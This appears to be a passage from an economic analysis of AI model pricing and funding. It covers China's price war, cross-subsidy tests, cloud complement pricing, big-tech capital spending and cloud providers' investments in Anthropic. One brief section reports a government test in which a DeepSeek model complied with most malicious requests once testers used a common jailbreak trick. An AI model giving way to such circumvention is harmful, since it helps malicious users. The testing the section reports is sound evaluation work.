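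DeepSeek then began to charge more at busy times. It announced a peak price of $1.77 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, according to *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026). From August, its off-peak prices were half the peak prices. In September it cut prices again with new models but kept the difference between peak and off-peak.

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens | Source |
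|---|---|---|---|
| May 6, 2024 | DeepSeek V2 | 1 yuan, input | KrASIA |
| May 15, 2024 | ByteDance Doubao Pro | 0.8 yuan | KrASIA |
| May 21, 2024 | Alibaba Qwen-Long | 0.5 yuan, down from 20 yuan | CDO Magazine |
| May 21, 2024 | Baidu ERNIE Speed and ERNIE Lite | Free | TechNode |
| Late May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.025 yuan, cached input | Global Times |
| Announced June 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.77 (about 12 yuan), output at peak hours | Jiang |

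The prices in the table don't fall steadily because they are for different things. Cached input is text the model has already processed, so handling it again takes little computation. Output is much more expensive to produce.

### Were the prices below cost?

Baidu almost certainly priced its free models below incremental cost, since each answer uses some electricity and chip time. It is less clear whether Alibaba priced Qwen-Long below cost. If 0.5 yuan covered the cost of running the model, the old price of 20 yuan was at least 40 times the cost. That is possible for a new product with few buyers, but Alibaba didn't publish the model's running costs.

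DeepSeek seems to have made money at very low prices. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that the company aims to earn back its equipment costs in ten months (CTB with Zhou Zhou, *The Price of Intelligence*, 2026). At that rate, equipment that lasts five years would bring in six times its cost, leaving a gross margin of about 83 percent before other costs.

The reported margin on DeepSeek's sales to programmers was close to this, at 82.9 percent for January to July 2026. Most of those months came before the permanent price cut, so the margin may have fallen since. But even if all those sales were at the old prices, a product that sold for 100 yuan would have cost about 17 yuan to supply. After a 75 percent cut, it would sell for 25 yuan, still above cost. This assumes that V4-Pro had a typical margin and that costs didn't rise.

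An industry insider told Global Times that DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of electricity alone. This claim is hard to reconcile with an 83 percent margin, unless the insider meant cached input, the cheapest item on the price list.

Falling inference costs explain much of the price decline. DeepSeek's September model needed only a quarter as much fast memory as the previous version to store earlier parts of a conversation, and DeepSeek then charged less for cached input and output. But falling costs can't explain the timing of the price cuts in May 2024, when Baidu made models free four hours after Alibaba's announcement. Firms timed their cuts in response to rivals, though efficiency helped determine how low they could go without losing money.

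An efficient firm can also force others to sell at a loss without doing so itself. CTB with Zhou Zhou estimate that renting the computing power to process a million input and a million output tokens with Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, costs about $17.70. Moonshot's own costs are probably different, but if they are anywhere near this figure, it would lose heavily by matching DeepSeek's prices. If it didn't match them, customers would leave for the cheaper product, even though DeepSeek had done nothing predatory.

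The large firms had other reasons to cut prices. Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Bet Big on AI to Boost Cloud Business* (2024) links the 2024 cuts to slow growth in cloud services. AI models and related services brought in only about $45 million, or 6.9 percent of Baidu's quarterly cloud revenue of 4.7 billion yuan. Giving up some of that revenue was a cheap way to attract customers who might buy other services. This looks more like loss leading than an attempt to drive out rivals, although a single price cut can do both.

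### Which labs retreated?

Some independent Chinese labs did retreat. Baichuan narrowed its focus to medicine, and 01.AI stopped training its largest models in early 2025 and turned to business tools built on other firms' models. This is what the theory predicts, but low prices were only one of their problems. Training kept getting more expensive, and in January 2025 DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model, R1, that anyone could download for free. A lab with a weaker model would have struggled to justify another large training run even if prices had stayed high.

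Other labs were still able to raise money. Zhipu and MiniMax each raised over $500 million by listing their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, after more than a year and a half of price cuts, and Moonshot continued to raise money privately. Stigler's reply therefore held for the stronger labs but not for every lab, and it isn't clear whether investors abandoned the weaker ones because of the price war or because their models had fallen behind.

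The large firms had also invested in some of the labs they were supposedly trying to destroy. Alibaba had backed several before the price war began, including Moonshot and MiniMax. It could still have gained by taking their customers, but any damage to these labs also reduced the value of its stakes in them.

When an independent lab gives its model away, a cloud provider can also hurt the lab by running that model and selling access for less than the lab charges, as Tencent could when it cut the price of running DeepSeek's models. Moonshot tried to prevent this with Kimi K3's license. The license lets smaller organizations run the model themselves but restricts large cloud providers from selling access to it, according to Xinhua's *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026).

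### Can anyone recover the losses?

Recoupment is the weakest part of the case against the Chinese firms. None of them controls the market, so a firm that raised its price would lose customers to the others. Free models make recoupment harder still, because a new seller can download one and rent chips instead of spending years on research. Prices rose in early 2026 and fell again within months, as one would expect if no firm could keep them high. DeepSeek's peak-hour charge is a poor example of recoupment because it mainly shifts demand to times when machines would otherwise sit idle.

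Firms might still recover their losses without raising prices, by selling more cloud services or showing more ads to people who came for the free products, but that would be loss leading rather than predatory pricing.

### The US market

Price competition in the United States intensified in August 2026, when OpenAI announced price cuts of 80 percent and 20 percent for two of its models and Anthropic abandoned a planned increase, according to *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026). Liu attributes these changes to Chinese models having become good enough to compete. Xinhua reports that some in the industry believe OpenAI wanted to raise barriers to entry and squeeze rivals that rent their computing power and are not yet profitable.

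OpenAI is an odd candidate for the role of deep-pocketed predator, because it also rents much of its computing power and is losing money. A firm that depends on outside investors could have its funding cut, just as its target could. Google fits the theory better because it could pay for a long price war out of its other profits, but being able to afford predatory pricing isn't evidence that Google is doing it.

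The largest independent US labs also have far more money than the theory's usual victim. OpenAI holds about $130 billion and Anthropic had $131 billion in the middle of 2026. Even if Anthropic lost $13.5 billion a quarter, the highest figure reported for OpenAI, that money would last more than two years, though its contracts for computing power could use it up sooner. A price war could still hurt these labs by making their results look bad before the next funding round, since they will need to keep raising money. Smaller labs are much easier targets because they have to show results sooner.

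Neither of the two leading independent labs has retreated so far. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the quarter that included OpenAI's price cuts. A company that sold below cost would also find it difficult to recoup its losses, because customers could switch to several well-funded US labs or cheap Chinese models if it raised prices.

### Safety testing during the price war

There is little public record of safety work at Chinese labs in this period. Since 2023, China has required public chatbots to pass a security assessment that strongly emphasizes political content, and the price cuts didn't remove that requirement. On May 21, 2024, the day Alibaba cut its prices, Zhipu and 15 other companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish plans for managing severe risks. Zhipu was the only Chinese lab in that first group.

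Tests of DeepSeek's models found weak safeguards. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a version of R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its restrictions. The US models in the comparison complied with 8 percent.

DeepSeek is a poor example of a lab that the price war left unable to afford better safeguards. If its margins in 2025 were anything like those of 2026, it had money to spend on testing and chose other priorities. Price pressure is a more plausible cause of weak safeguards at labs that were losing money and needed to impress investors quickly. To show that price pressure made these labs less careful, researchers would have to compare their testing before and after May 2024, or compare testing at labs that cut prices with testing at similar labs that didn't. The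 firms have published too little about their testing for outsiders to do either.

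## Funding AI from the profits of other products

Google could outlast an independent lab in a price war because its advertising profits could cover its losses on AI. Economists call it cross-subsidy when a firm uses one product's profits to cover another's incremental losses. Amazon and Microsoft could do the same with profits from cloud services, and Meta with profits from advertising. But a large AI budget at a profitable company doesn't prove cross-subsidy, since the AI products may earn enough to cover their own costs.

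### Faulhaber's test

In 1975, the economist Gerald Faulhaber published a test for cross-subsidy in public enterprises. Under this test, a product receives a subsidy if its revenue doesn't cover its incremental cost. Suppose a firm spends $100 million a year and would spend $60 million without its chatbot. The chatbot's incremental cost is $40 million, so if it brings in $30 million, it fails the test by $10 million.

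Faulhaber also gave a version of the test that starts from the other products. Supplying them alone would cost $60 million. If the firm breaks even, these products bring in $70 million, so their customers pay the missing $10 million. *Maximizing US Postal Service Profits from Competitive Products* says regulators can use either version, with some complications when the enterprise doesn't break even. Large technology firms earn far more than they spend on running their businesses. Their cloud customers may pay more than the stand-alone cost simply because the cloud is profitable, so the incremental version is more useful for AI.

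Thirty years later, Faulhaber complained in *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services* (2005) that people often misunderstood and misapplied his tests. One easy mistake is to check products only one at a time. Suppose a chatbot and a coding agent use the same model, which cost $60 million to train. Each product costs another $10 million to run and brings in $30 million. Dropping either one would save only $10 million and lose $30 million of revenue, so each passes the test. Dropping both would save $80 million and lose $60 million of revenue, so the pair receives a subsidy of $20 million.

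Shared data centers make the test much harder to apply. The same chips can train Google's models, answer search queries, and serve cloud customers. An accountant can split the chips' cost among these uses by hours or by revenue, but neither method shows how much Google would save by dropping a product. Berg and Weisman, writing about telephone pricing, prefer a rough estimate of the right number, even when the wrong one can be calculated precisely.

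The right measure of a chatbot's cost depends on what else the firm could do with the chips. Suppose the chatbot brings in $2 for each hour it occupies a chip, and the electricity costs 50 cents. If the chip would otherwise sit idle, the chatbot easily covers its cost. If a cloud customer would pay $4 for the same hour, the firm gives up $4 to earn $2, so the chatbot runs below cost even though its price and users haven't changed. Microsoft was closer to the second case in October 2026, when its finance chief told analysts that demand still exceeded supply, according to *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026).

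How much a firm saves by dropping an AI product also depends on the time allowed. Dropping it next month saves little because the firm has already bought the chips, but over three years the firm could buy fewer. Short-lived equipment such as chips took about 75 percent of Microsoft's capital spending in the quarter to September 2026, up from half a year earlier, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's results. Firms could therefore avoid a growing share of their AI costs within a few years.

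Published accounts don't separate these costs. Microsoft reports its Azure cloud service and its office software in one segment, which had revenue of $76.8 billion that quarter. Since 2023, Alphabet has recorded the development of its general AI models as a company-wide expense, outside the results of search and cloud. Google Cloud's reported profit is therefore higher than it would be if the cloud business paid its share of the cost of training Gemini.

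### Pricing a model to sell cloud services

A model and a cloud service are complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable. A firm that sells both may want to charge less for the model than a firm that sells only the model.

Suppose that at a price of *p*, a model attracts 100 − 4*p* users, and each user costs 10 to serve. A lab that sells only the model earns (*p* − 10)(100 − 4*p*), which is highest at a price of 17.5. At that price, it gets 30 users and earns 225. Now suppose a cloud firm owns the model and also makes a profit of 20 per user on storage, databases, and other services. The firm earns (*p* + 10)(100 − 4*p*), which is highest at a price of 7.5.

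| | Lab | Cloud firm at the lab's price | Cloud firm at its best price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 17.5 | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| Users | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Profit or loss on the model | 225 | 225 | −175 |
| Cloud profit | 0 | 600 | 1,400 |
| Total profit | 225 | 825 | 1,225 |

The cloud firm loses 2.5 on every user of the model but earns 400 more in total than it would at the higher price. This gain doesn't depend on any rival closing, so the price is not predatory. The most profitable price in this example is 17.5 minus half the cloud profit per user. It falls below cost when that profit exceeds 15 and reaches zero at 35.

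An independent lab with an equally good model must match the cloud firm's price of 7.5 but has no cloud profit to cover its losses. If the two firms split the 70 users equally, the lab loses 87.5. It could survive by cutting its cost below 7.5, selling a complementary product of its own, or offering a better model. If customers value its model at 10 more than the cloud firm's, it can charge 17.5. But it has to keep that lead, so cheap models from cloud firms can push an independent lab to release better models sooner.

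The cloud firm can better afford to wait, but it also has a reason to hurry because it gives up more by waiting. If it loses ten users to a delay, it loses 200 in cloud profit and saves 25 on the model, for a net loss of 175. A lab that charges 17.5 would lose only 75 from the same delay.

The example assumes that the cloud firm earns the cloud profit only if customers choose its own model. Amazon's position is different because its Bedrock service also sells models from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Moonshot, according to its third-quarter results (Amazon, 2026). A customer who runs Claude there may buy just as much storage as one who runs Amazon's Nova. If so, Amazon gains from cheap models regardless of who makes them, and has less reason to sell its own at a loss.

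*现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of Amazon's October call with investors, reports that chief executive Andy Jassy expects six to eight comparable frontier models within two or three years. Jassy also said that data stored in Amazon's cloud attracts AI work, which in turn increases sales of ordinary computing, storage, and networking. If he is right, this strengthens Amazon's case for selling every developer's models more than its case for winning with its own Nova models.

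### Defending search

An established firm may also fund AI to protect what it already sells. Google's search business brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That was half of Alphabet's revenue. An assistant that answers questions directly, whether from Google or a rival, could take much of this business.

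Kenneth Arrow showed in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an innovation than a newcomer would, because some of the new profit replaces profit it already earns. Economists call this the replacement effect. Suppose a company earns $100 million from search, and an assistant that costs $30 million to develop would earn $120 million but end the search business. A newcomer would develop the assistant, but the search company wouldn't, because its earnings would rise by only $20 million, which is less than the development cost.

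Competition can make the assistant worth building. Suppose a rival is about to launch one, which would reduce the search company's profit to $30 million if the company did nothing. If the company launches its own, it earns $70 million from search and the assistant together. The assistant adds $40 million, more than its $30 million cost. The replacement effect therefore slows an incumbent only while no rival is about to launch a competing product. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, the effect gave Google much less reason to wait.

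Google's recent results suggest that its search business is under threat. Growth in search revenue slowed from 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 17 percent in the second and 12 percent in the third, according to *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Meanwhile, Xinhua reports that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years.

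People may be searching more but clicking on fewer advertisements per search. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that paid clicks rose by 8 percent in the third quarter, compared with 11 percent over the first nine months. Advertisers paid 4 percent more per click, so weak demand for advertising is a less likely explanation for the slowdown. If Google's own AI answers are replacing clicks, it is accepting the loss that Arrow described to avoid a larger loss to its rivals.

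### Meta's free models

Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it gains if the AI it uses becomes cheap. From 2023 to 2025, it let people download the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its Llama models. In a July 2024 open letter, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that this didn't undercut Meta's revenue, because selling access to models wasn't its business. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system the way Meta's apps had long depended on Apple's phones.

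Free weights also limit what other labs can charge, since customers can rent chips and run the free model themselves. This helps companies that use AI, but leaves independent labs that sell it with less revenue to spend on their next model or on safety work.

Meta has since changed its policy. In April 2026, it introduced Muse Spark through its own apps and a paid service for programmers, without downloadable weights (Xu, Wang and colleagues, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, 2026). In October it launched Muse Wonder, which Meta (2026) calls its first frontier model. A company that sells access to its best model has a reason not to release the weights for free.

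Xu and colleagues explain when a developer would make this choice. In their model, a developer sets a fee and decides how much to disclose about its AI model. A business customer adapts the AI model for its own users and gets better at working with it before a rival arrives. If the customer's experience matters little, the developer can't keep the customer cheaply, so it discloses everything and charges a high fee before the rival arrives. If experience matters more, the developer discloses less to make switching harder. If it matters a lot, the developer lowers its fee so that the customer builds up experience early, as in penetration pricing.

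Meta's move away from open weights loosely resembles the middle case. The model describes a developer that earns its revenue from fees, while Meta's main return on AI still comes from better advertising. Meta may also simply have decided that its newest AI models were too expensive to share with competitors.

### Paying for an option

A firm might fund AI because it doesn't know how large the market will be. Suppose maintaining a lab until the firm finds out costs $10 billion. There is a one-in-five chance that the market will be worth $100 billion to the firm, and otherwise it will be worth nothing. If the market is large, entering it will cost another $40 billion. The lab therefore gives the firm a one-in-five chance of gaining $60 billion, which is worth $12 billion on average. That is more than the lab costs, so the lab is worth funding even though the firm will probably lose the $10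 billion. Committing the full $50 billion at the start would be a bad bet, since the average return is only $20 billion.

Pichai made a similar argument in July 2024, when he told investors that investing too little in AI was much riskier than investing too much. But an option is valuable because the firm can stop investing. Rijo reports that Alphabet's latest filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031. These cover the whole company, not only AI, but spending on this scale is hard to describe as a small payment to keep a choice open.

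A cloud provider can reduce its risk by renting out its AI lab's chips if the lab fails. This works well if the lab fails because a rival has a better model, since the rival will need chips. But if customers lose interest in AI altogether, every provider would have spare chips at once, and they would be hard to rent out.

### The free browser and Android

In the 1990s, Microsoft gave away its Internet Explorer browser to protect Windows. It spent more than $100 million a year developing the browser, while its rival Netscape initially charged for its own, Navigator. Microsoft feared that programmers would write software to run on Navigator instead of Windows, and that people would then no longer need Windows.

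In 2001, a US appeals court held that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. The court objected mainly to restrictive deals with computer makers and internet providers, and to steps that made Internet Explorer hard to remove. It didn't condemn Microsoft for giving the browser away. It also rejected a finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolize browsers, and canceled an order to break up the company.

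Google began offering phone makers its Android operating system for free in 2008. Android protected Google's search business from companies such as Apple and Microsoft, which could otherwise have controlled how people searched on their phones. In 2018, the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for the conditions it attached to Android. Phone makers that wanted Google's app store had to install its search app and browser, and Google restricted their use of other versions of Android. An EU court upheld most of the decision in 2022 but cut the fine to €4.125 billion.

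Once a company has paid to develop a browser or an operating system, it can give away extra copies at almost no cost. A chatbot uses chip time for every answer, so offering one for free is a more expensive way to protect another business.

The browser war also affected the pace of development. Microsoft released six major versions of Internet Explorer from 1995 to 2001, while Netscape went from market leader to minor competitor. Microsoft did not release the next version until 2006. It had less to gain from a quick release once it had won. If this pattern carries over to AI, developers will hurry most while they still have strong rivals.

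### Capital spending in 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, and Meta together spent over $210 billion on data centers and other capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. Amazon planned to spend the most, over 70 percent more than the $128 billion it spent in 2025, according to D'Innocenzio.

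The table compares this spending with the cash the companies generated. Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus what it pays for property and equipment. Most of the quarterly figures come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese comparison of the companies' results.

| Company | Capital spending, third quarter | Cash from operations | Free cash flow | Cloud operating profit | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
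|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | About $42 billion | −$33.5 billion | $17.8 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | About $42 billion | −$9.1 billion | $11.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | – | $18.6 billion | Not reported separately | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $32.8 billion | −$2.1 billion | – | $135–145 billion |

For Amazon and Alphabet, cash from operations equals capital spending plus free cash flow. This doesn't hold for Microsoft, because its capital spending includes leased equipment.

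The cloud businesses are very profitable. Amazon's cloud business earned 63 percent of the company's operating profit in the quarter. Google Cloud's profit was $11.1 billion, up from $3.6 billion a year earlier. Much of the capital spending goes to these profitable businesses, so not all of it is a subsidy to AI. At Amazon, any cross-subsidy probably goes from the cloud business to the company's own AI lab.

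But even these profits no longer cover capital spending at Amazon, Alphabet, or Meta. In the third quarter, cash from operations paid for about 56 percent of that spending at Amazon, 82 percent at Alphabet, and 94 percent at Meta. Over a full year, Amazon's figure was about 80 percent. 王 notes that Alphabet's shortfall also reflects a $5.2 billion EU fine and a larger stock of the chips it sells to other companies. Microsoft still covered its spending and returned $10.2 billion to shareholders.

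The other three have had to draw on savings, borrow, or sell shares. In October and November 2025, Meta, Alphabet, and Amazon sold roughly $70 billion of bonds between them. Alphabet then raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June 2026. This was more than five times its cash shortfall for the second and third quarters combined, because it was preparing for capital spending expected to reach $300 billion in 2027. Operations still paid for most of Alphabet's spending, so one analyst quoted by Gerut overstated the change in concluding that the company was now paying for AI with its shareholders' money instead of its own cash.

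Meta plans to create a new class of stock and move money from its virtual reality business to AI (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). The rating agency S&P expects six large AI spenders, including Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029.

A lab funded by its parent's search profits doesn't need to impress outside investors before its next funding round. This advantage weakens if the parent itself has to raise money, because its investors may want to see AI revenue soon.

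### Strategy or spare cash?

The firms may also be spending so much because their managers have too much company cash to spend. Michael Jensen made this argument about large companies in his 1986 paper *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*. He defined free cash flow more narrowly than accountants do, as the cash left after a company has funded every project worth its cost. Shareholders would like that money back, but managers often prefer to keep it because running a larger company brings them more power and usually more pay. Jensen thought debt could help, since it forces managers to pay cash out.

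His main example was the oil industry. After prices rose in the 1970s, oil companies had far more cash than good places to drill. They kept exploring anyway and bought unrelated businesses. Mobil bought the owner of the Montgomery Ward department stores and Exxon bought an electrical equipment maker, and both deals turned out badly.

Amazon doesn't fit the simplest version of this argument, because it is spending far more cash than it has to spare. Lenders and new shareholders also have to agree to each round of outside funding, a check that cash-rich oil companies didn't face. This check is weaker at Meta and Alphabet, where founders hold special shares that give them control. Meta's other investors can't replace Mark Zuckerberg, though they can refuse to buy new shares.

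Share prices offer some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. Alphabet's shares fell by 12.6 percent after its October results, their largest one-day fall ever. Microsoft's rose after it reported lower capital spending than planned. Both reactions fit Jensen's view that shareholders want less spending. But Alphabet had left its 2026 spending forecast unchanged and reported disappointing search growth, and Microsoft's cloud business had grown faster than expected. A better test would use days when a company announces only a change in its spending plans. Jensen cited a study of this kind, which found that oil companies' shares tended to fall when the companies announced more exploration.

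Returns on the newest data centers would be better evidence than average cloud profits, since a company can earn high profits from old data centers while wasting money on new ones. Amazon's cloud business was earning about $26 billion a year more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Over the same year, Amazon spent about $211 billion on property and equipment, so the extra profit was about 12 percent of the spending. That spending isn't obviously wasteful, especially since it includes data centers that haven't opened yet, as well as warehouses. But the calculation is crude, because some of the extra profit came from equipment Amazon had bought earlier.

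Researchers could also look for changes in a company's cash that have nothing to do with AI. Owen Lamont did this for oil companies in *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997). After oil prices collapsed in 1986, the companies also cut investment in their other businesses, even though those businesses hadn't necessarily become less promising. A similar test for AI could use a large legal penalty or a recession that reduced advertising revenue. If Meta then cut its AI budget while its prospects in AI stayed the same, the budget must have depended partly on spare cash. If Meta borrowed to keep the budget unchanged, strategy would be the better explanation, though a founder determined to build AI however much it cost might do the same.

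Meta's record gives some support to Jensen's argument. Its virtual reality business lost more than $70 billion from 2021 to 2025, and Zuckerberg kept funding it long after many investors had lost patience. Moving that money to AI could be a sensible response to a better opportunity, or another expensive project by a manager whom shareholders can't remove. The strategic explanation would be more convincing if Meta published clear targets for how much AI should add to its advertising revenue and cut spending when it missed them.

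## Investments that return as cloud revenue

When a cloud provider invests in an outside lab, some of the money can come back within months, because the lab needs compute and the provider sells it. This is vendor finance, in which a supplier lends to or invests in a customer that then buys from it. Car companies have lent money to buyers for about a century, and the practice is widely accepted. In AI, the sums are so large that critics call it circular financing and worry that suppliers are creating the demand they report to their shareholders.

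### Following the money

Suppose a cloud provider buys $10 billion of new shares in a lab.

1. The provider pays the lab. It now holds shares instead of cash, so its revenue and profit don't change.
2. The lab orders compute. The order adds to the provider's backlog of contracts, but not yet to its revenue.
3. The provider delivers the compute. It books the lab's payments as revenue, and what remains after costs as operating profit.
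4. Another investor buys shares in the lab at a higher price. The provider raises the value of its own stake and may report the increase as profit, although nobody has paid it anything.

Profit therefore rises when the provider delivers compute and when it revalues its stake upward. The loop also makes free cash flow look stronger, because that measure excludes spending on shares. Amazon paid $15 billion for OpenAI shares and $10 billion for Anthropic shares in the first half of 2026. Neither purchase lowered its free cash flow, but the two labs' payments for compute raised it.

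### What the shares really cost

Suppose the lab spends the whole $10 billion on the provider's services, which have a gross margin of 40 percent. The provider gets its $10 billion back and spends $6 billion delivering the services, so it has paid a net $6 billion for $10 billion of shares.

This calculation makes the shares look cheaper than they are if the lab would have bought some compute anyway. If it would have bought $4 billion worth, the provider would have earned $1.6 billion without investing. Investing leaves the provider down $6 billion, so the shares really cost it $7.6 billion once that forgone profit is included.

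The bargain disappears if the provider could have sold the same capacity to someone else.

| What would have happened otherwise | Cash with the investment | Cash without it | True cost of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capacity sits idle | −$6 billion | $0 | $6 billion |
| The lab buys $4 billion anyway | −$6 billion | $1.6 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Other customers pay $10 billion for the capacity | −$6 billion | $4 billion | $10 billion |
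| Other customers pay $12 billion for the capacity | −$6 billion | $6 billion | $12 billion |

A cloud provider that can already sell all its capacity gains little by paying a customer to use some, because the shares it gets in return cost whatever other customers would have paid for that capacity. Amazon was probably in this position in 2026. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that even $220 billion of capital spending wouldn't provide enough capacity to meet the year's demand, according to *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

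Amazon had other reasons to invest. It could expect its Anthropic shares to rise in value, and it wanted a large customer for the chips it designs. Its agreement with Anthropic includes obligations about how well those chips perform, according to Amazon's first-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026).

### Telling a subsidy from an investment

The provider's cost doesn't show how much subsidy the lab received. To find that, add up both deals:

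subsidy = (price paid for the shares − what an unconnected investor would pay) + (market price of the compute − price charged).

If unconnected investors would pay only $8 billion for the shares in the example, and the lab pays the market price for compute, the lab receives a $2 billion subsidy. It benefits as much as if the provider had sold it $10 billion of compute for $8 billion. If the shares really cost the provider $7.6 billion, the provider still gains $400 million. It also reports $10 billion of revenue rather than $8 billion, and its other customers don't see a discount they could ask for.

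Financing that a lab must spend with its supplier can be expensive. Broadcom, which leases AI chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes instead of cash, and Anthropic can't use the notes for anything else. They carry 9 percent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, $1 billion of postponed rent would grow to about $1.31 billion in three years. This is vendor finance, but it is a subsidy only if an independent lender would have charged Anthropic more than 9 percent.

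### Amazon and Google in Anthropic

Amazon and Google had put about $51 billion into Anthropic by the time it listed. Most of it arrived in 2026.

| Investor | Period | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Third quarter of 2023 to fourth quarter of 2025 | $8 billion | Convertible notes |
| Amazon | Second quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | Non-voting preferred shares |
| Google | Under an agreement of March 2026 | $10 billion | Non-voting preferred shares |
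| Google | Other purchases before the listing | About $13 billion | – |
| Google | November 2026 | $10 billion | Non-voting shares at the public price of $83 |

Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* reports Amazon's 2026 purchases, and Zinner gives the details of Google's March agreement. According to *Anthropic's S-1*, by the share-trading firm Augment, one of Anthropic's 2026 funding rounds included $15 billion that cloud providers had already pledged. If Amazon supplied $5 billion of that, Google supplied the other $10 billion, and had invested only about $3 billion before 2026.

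About $1.8 billion of Amazon's convertible notes had become shares before the listing. The remaining $6.2 billion carries no interest and can convert into 1.84 billion shares at an average of about $3.37 each, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, an analysis of the final prospectus by the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026). Those shares were worth $152.8 billion at the offering price. The interest Amazon gave up would have been far less, about $560 million a year at Broadcom's rate of 9 percent.

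The notes also protect Amazon if Anthropic fails. When they fall due, Amazon can subtract what Anthropic owes it from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements, which Zinner calls a right of set-off. Suppose Anthropic couldn't repay the $6.2 billion and Amazon owed it $2 billion. Amazon could keep the $2 billion as partial repayment, rather than pay it to Anthropic and wait with the other creditors for its own money.

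Caps limit Amazon to 12 percent of Anthropic and Google to 14.99 percent, though each investor can waive its own. Amazon did not waive its cap for the listing, so notes covering about 1.55 billion shares cannot convert until there is room under it. Even so, Amazon held 14.6 percent after the listing, so the cap must be based on a larger share count than the usual one. If all its notes converted, Amazon would own 23.6 percent.

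The price Amazon paid for Anthropic shares in April 2026 is the best public evidence on whether these investments are subsidies. Amazon bought $5 billion of shares at a valuation of $350 billion, although other investors had recently offered to buy at more than $800 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). At $800 billion, the same shares would have cost about $11.4 billion. Measured by share price alone, Anthropic gave Amazon a discount of about $6.4 billion, so the investment did not subsidize Anthropic.

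But Anthropic also promised that month to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. If Amazon charged about 6 percent less than the market price for that compute, the discount would cancel out its gain from the cheap shares. Anthropic blacked out many of the prices in its contracts with suppliers, so outsiders can't tell which side did better. Amazon may also have agreed on the share price earlier, since that price matches Anthropic's valuation in its February funding round, not counting the money raised.

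### Where the gains appear

When outside investors pay more for Anthropic's shares, Amazon counts the gain on its Anthropic preferred shares as profit. It records the gain on its convertible notes in a separate part of its accounts and counts it as profit only when the notes convert.

In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon gained $16.8 billion on Anthropic, equal to 42 percent of its profit before tax. Anthropic's higher share price accounted for $12.3 billion of the gain, and converting notes accounted for $4.5 billion. In the second quarter, Amazon had $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mainly from Anthropic, according to Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026) of S&P Global. In the third quarter, Amazon adjusted the value of its preferred shares in Anthropic by only $39 million, because no new funding round had changed the price.

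These swings can hide how Amazon's own business is doing. Its quarterly operating profit rose from $17.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $28.1 billion a year later, but its net income fell slightly. Amazon attributes the fall mainly to a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic in the 2025 quarter.

The notes have gained even more value. On September 30, Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion, about $140 billion more than it had lent. Anthropic treats the notes as debt, and their rising value accounts for $94.3 billion of its net loss in the first nine months of the year. Anthropic valued the notes at $130.5 billion, $15.7 billion less than Amazon did, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two companies' filings.

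Google's parent, Alphabet, has reported an unrealized gain of $117 billion on its stake in Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg. Alphabet doesn't name Anthropic in its 2026 filings and attributes its gains largely to "a private company".

Now that Anthropic is listed, the gains will depend on its share price. Amazon carried its Anthropic preferred shares at $92.5 billion in September, and they were worth about $136 billion at the offering price. If Anthropic's shares end the year near that price, Amazon could report roughly $44 billion of extra profit for the fourth quarter. A fall in the share price could reduce Amazon's profit just as suddenly.

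A supplier can't create these gains by investing alone, because someone else has to pay a higher price. Outside investors did so repeatedly in 2026, but suppliers also invested in the funding rounds that set the new prices, so the prices weren't completely independent of the suppliers.

### Nvidia and its customers

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, also finances its customers, but the money returns to it less directly. It may invest in a lab that rents capacity from a cloud provider, which buys Nvidia's chips.

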